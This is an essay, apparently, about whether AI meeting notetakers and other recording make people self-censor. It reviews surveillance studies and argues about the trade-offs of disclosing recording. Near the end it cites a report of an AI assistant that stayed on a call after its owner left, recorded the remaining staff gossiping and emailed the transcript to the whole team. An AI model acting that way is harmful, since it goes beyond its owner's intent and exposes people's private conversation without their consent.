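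The Wikipedia readers Penney studied were alone with a screen, and the observer they had in mind could put people in prison. The builder is talking to a customer and has more to fear from an annoyed supplier, so Penney's 10% figure can't be applied to meetings. But his results suggest that people may give up something lawful because they have heard that someone might be watching, even with no light or banner to warn them.

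### A year of cameras at home

People might stop minding a recorder if it stayed long enough. For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues installed video cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households and logged the residents' use of computers, smartphones, televisions and customer cards. The 12 participants answered questionnaires every month for a year, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

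All but one of the 12 participants found the surveillance annoying, worrying or even infuriating, according to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), an account from Aalto University. The computer logging bothered them as much as the cameras did. Their reactions levelled off after about three months, and by the end of the study 10 of them said they had got used to the lack of privacy, CNN later reported.

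Oulasvirta and colleagues think the reactions levelled off largely because participants had learned to control what the system could capture, rather than through habituation alone. All but one had given up some activity or hidden it from the sensors, and some went to internet cafés to search the web. Oulasvirta said the new routines made the home "fragile", since any unexpected social event could disrupt them.

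People who get used to a recorder may forget about it and go back to acting naturally, or they may rearrange their lives until it no longer captures much that matters to them. In either case, they would say that it had stopped bothering them. In an office, for example, staff might move their frank conversations into the corridor. The complaints would stop and the transcripts would look normal, but the manager would hear less.

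With 12 people and no comparison group, the study can't show how common either response is. Everyone volunteered through an internet advertisement, so people who hate cameras probably never applied. One household left after six months because its members found the loss of privacy unbearable, so the remaining households seemed more comfortable as a group than the original ten had been.

### What we know about meetings with AI

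Research on AI notetakers is much weaker than any of this. It consists of vendor data, interviews, one researcher's diary and surveys of what people expect to do, rather than controlled experiments.

*Power Dynamics in Meetings*, by the meeting software company Read AI, has the largest dataset, covering 159,870 meetings over 60 days. It found that women spoke about 9% more than men relative to their share of the participants, and that managers spoke only about 3% more than non-managers. Read AI suggests that people who know software is capturing their words pay more attention to how much they talk, which gives women more room to speak.

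Read AI's dataset contains no meetings without the software, so the company can compare its figures only with older research on other meetings. It acknowledges that companies that buy such tools may already run fairer meetings. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) nevertheless said that recording leads junior staff to speak nearly as much as managers.

Other results in the same data don't fit the explanation very well. When some people shared a conference room and others joined remotely, those in the room spoke more than five times as much per person. Read AI says this is because people in the room had no visible reminder of the software. It therefore attributes equal speaking time to awareness of the AI and unequal speaking time to a lack of awareness, without having measured awareness in either case. Women were also off camera and muted 19% more often than men. Even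 equal speaking time wouldn't show that anybody was being frank.

Staff without management roles might be more likely to say less, though the evidence only hints at this. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), a study of AI tools that prompt people to reflect on a meeting's goals, some participants feared that the AI would judge them and call them out for straying off topic. Those without management roles were particularly worried, partly because they expected their colleagues to then criticise them. However, this AI interrupted the meeting with questions, which an ordinary notetaker doesn't do.

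Non-native speakers may fear that a recording will make their grammatical mistakes permanent, and so read out prepared statements or speak less. This claim comes from *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026), an article from ASAE, an American society for people who run associations. The claim is plausible, but the article offers no measurements.

People may also tailor what they say to the software. Alex Dukhovny, an executive at the communications company Intratem, said in Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* that workers learn to drop keywords into a conversation so that their points reach the summary. Elena Zelencova of the AI company Chatim described people "speaking for the record, as opposed to thinking out loud". Both were giving their impressions, not reporting a study, but if they are right, a notetaker could lead people to share less with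 each other even as they talk more.

The most detailed account of self-censorship comes from one researcher, who logged their own speech for seven months to personalise an AI communication aid. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes how they increasingly avoided certain words and tones over the first two weeks. Conversations with someone in a bar, with colleagues and late at night with a close friend all felt different when they were logged. One person's diary can't establish what is typical, and this person was paying unusually close attention. But they had chosen the system and were using it for their own benefit, which suggests that self-censorship doesn't always come from distrust of whoever is recording.

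On most other questions, the only evidence is what people say they would do. Patients have predicted which subjects they would avoid in front of a scribe, and bystanders have predicted how they would react to camera glasses, but researchers didn't check what either group went on to do. In the survey for *AutoMeet*, 33 of 35 engineers said they would use an AI notetaker if its makers dealt with concerns such as data security. That result can help a company judge whether its staff might agree to a notetaker, but not whether they would admit in front of one that a project was late.

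### Does it matter that the listener is a machine?

People may relax more when only software is listening, since no person is there to gossip or think less of them. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments on tracking at work that support this. People were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than by other people, because they worried less about negative judgements and so felt freer.

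Another set of experiments suggests the opposite. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 107 people to recall occasions when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. People criticised the algorithm more and were more inclined to resist it. In two further experiments, with 157 and 117 participants, people came up with ideas while a human or an algorithm supposedly monitored and evaluated them. They again criticised the algorithm more, and they came up with ideas less successfully under it. In a fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and they were more inclined to resist monitoring by an algorithm than by a human.

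The two papers may contradict each other less than they seem to. Raveendhran and Fast studied how people respond when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that no human is observing them. Schlund and Zitek's algorithm evaluated people as well as monitoring them. In the call-centre experiment, people felt less constrained and less inclined to resist when the algorithm's purpose was described as helping workers to develop. In both papers, people seem to dislike being judged more than being monitored by a machine. Neither paper compared an AI listener with no listener, which is the choice the manager faces before the call.

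A notetaker doesn't fit either description neatly. Software processes the builder's words first, but the manager then reads the result and may forward it. Telling the builder that "it's only software" might make them more open by misleading them about their audience.

People who talk *to* an AI divide along similar lines. In the interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), six disabled participants said that telling an AI assistant about their disabilities was freer or easier than telling a person. One was more willing to tell an AI than an Uber driver about their sight loss. Other participants said the opposite, and the difference depended on whom they thought they were telling. The six knew that a company was behind the assistant but didn't say this affected what they said about disability.

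In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by a bot said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or evaluated. Some participants also gave shallower answers because they had no human listener to engage. These findings are only suggestive, because the participants were talking to an AI, whereas the builder is trying to please a person while worrying about an AI that is silently listening.

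Evidence from actual workplaces comes mostly from workers' own reports. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 online pieceworkers in Europe in three rounds. They argue that whether these workers comply with, adapt to or resist monitoring depends partly on decontextualisation, the loss of context when a system turns their work into data, much as a summary can omit a speaker's caveat. The workers described their own responses, but nobody observed their behaviour.

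### Does the warning do the harm?

If people do hold back in front of recorders, better disclosure may make them hold back more. Few people will censor themselves because of a light they never notice, but a signal that everyone notices and understands might stop the builder from mentioning the supplier. Participants in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), researchers who interview people for a living, thought they had an ethical duty to disclose an AI's involvement but feared that doing so would damage rapport and trust. Their fear is reasonable, but it is not a measured effect.

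A notice can make people keep quiet even when nothing is being recorded, contrary to the usual reply that the recording does the harm and the notice only reveals it. Suppose the builder sees a banner saying that AI notes are on, but the software has crashed. The builder keeps quiet anyway because they believe they are being recorded. If the software is running without a banner, the builder speaks freely, the manager forwards the recap, and the supplier finds out who doubted them. In that case the recording does the damage, and a notice would have prevented it.

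The reply is therefore only partly right, though an argument for disclosure should admit that notice alone can cause silence. But the two harms fall on different people. When the builder keeps quiet, the manager loses useful information, and the builder may lose something too if the project suffers. Secrecy keeps the builder talking frankly, which gives the manager that information but leaves the builder with most of the risk and no chance to decide whether to take it.

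Secret recording also preserves candour only while people don't suspect it. By mid-2026 more than a fifth of the American workers surveyed for Kolmogorov Law couldn't say whether anyone had recorded their meetings. Suppose a hidden notetaker records three of the builder's ten weekly calls. If a 30% chance of being recorded makes the builder cautious, they will hold back on all ten, including the seven that aren't recorded. With a signal they could trust, they would hold back on only three. A less cautious builder would speak freely on all ten without a signal, and three of those conversations would end up on a vendor's servers. Reliable notice would make this second builder somewhat less candid, but the first could speak freely again when nobody was recording.

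Nobody knows how many people resemble each builder. Penney's results suggest that some are like the cautious one, because readers seem to have avoided some articles after learning of a secret surveillance programme. These readers couldn't tell whether anyone was watching them in particular, and no signal could reassure them that nobody was.

The notice is the main problem when it makes the software sound more intrusive than it is. If the manager's screen shows live captions for a deaf colleague and the software deletes each line after a minute, a banner saying "recording" will frighten people for no good reason, and the remedy is a more accurate notice. Oulasvirta told CNN that his team could make surveillance seem less threatening simply by telling people who was watching and why, and Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment also suggests that a benign purpose helps. But when NYU Langone's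 researchers told patients more about a medical scribe, fewer of them agreed to it. Details reassure people only if they are comfortable with what they learn. If a firm describes a notetaker as a tool for staff development and later uses the transcripts to decide who gets promoted, its staff will have spoken candidly because of a false promise.

Disclosure also makes any loss of candour a problem for the person who can do something about it. A manager who announces the notetaker and then notices that nobody will discuss the supplier can switch it off for ten minutes and ask again. If the notetaker is hidden, the manager gets both the frank remark and the transcript, so has no reason to switch it off.

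If people get used to a notice and forget the recorder, they speak candidly again but lose the protection the notice gave them. Fortune describes calls in which an AI assistant stayed on after its owner left, recorded the remaining staff gossiping, and emailed the transcript to the whole team. Those people may well have seen the assistant's name at the start. A reminder when the owner left would have saved them some embarrassment. Reminders every few minutes would protect people more, but might also stop them from speaking candidly.
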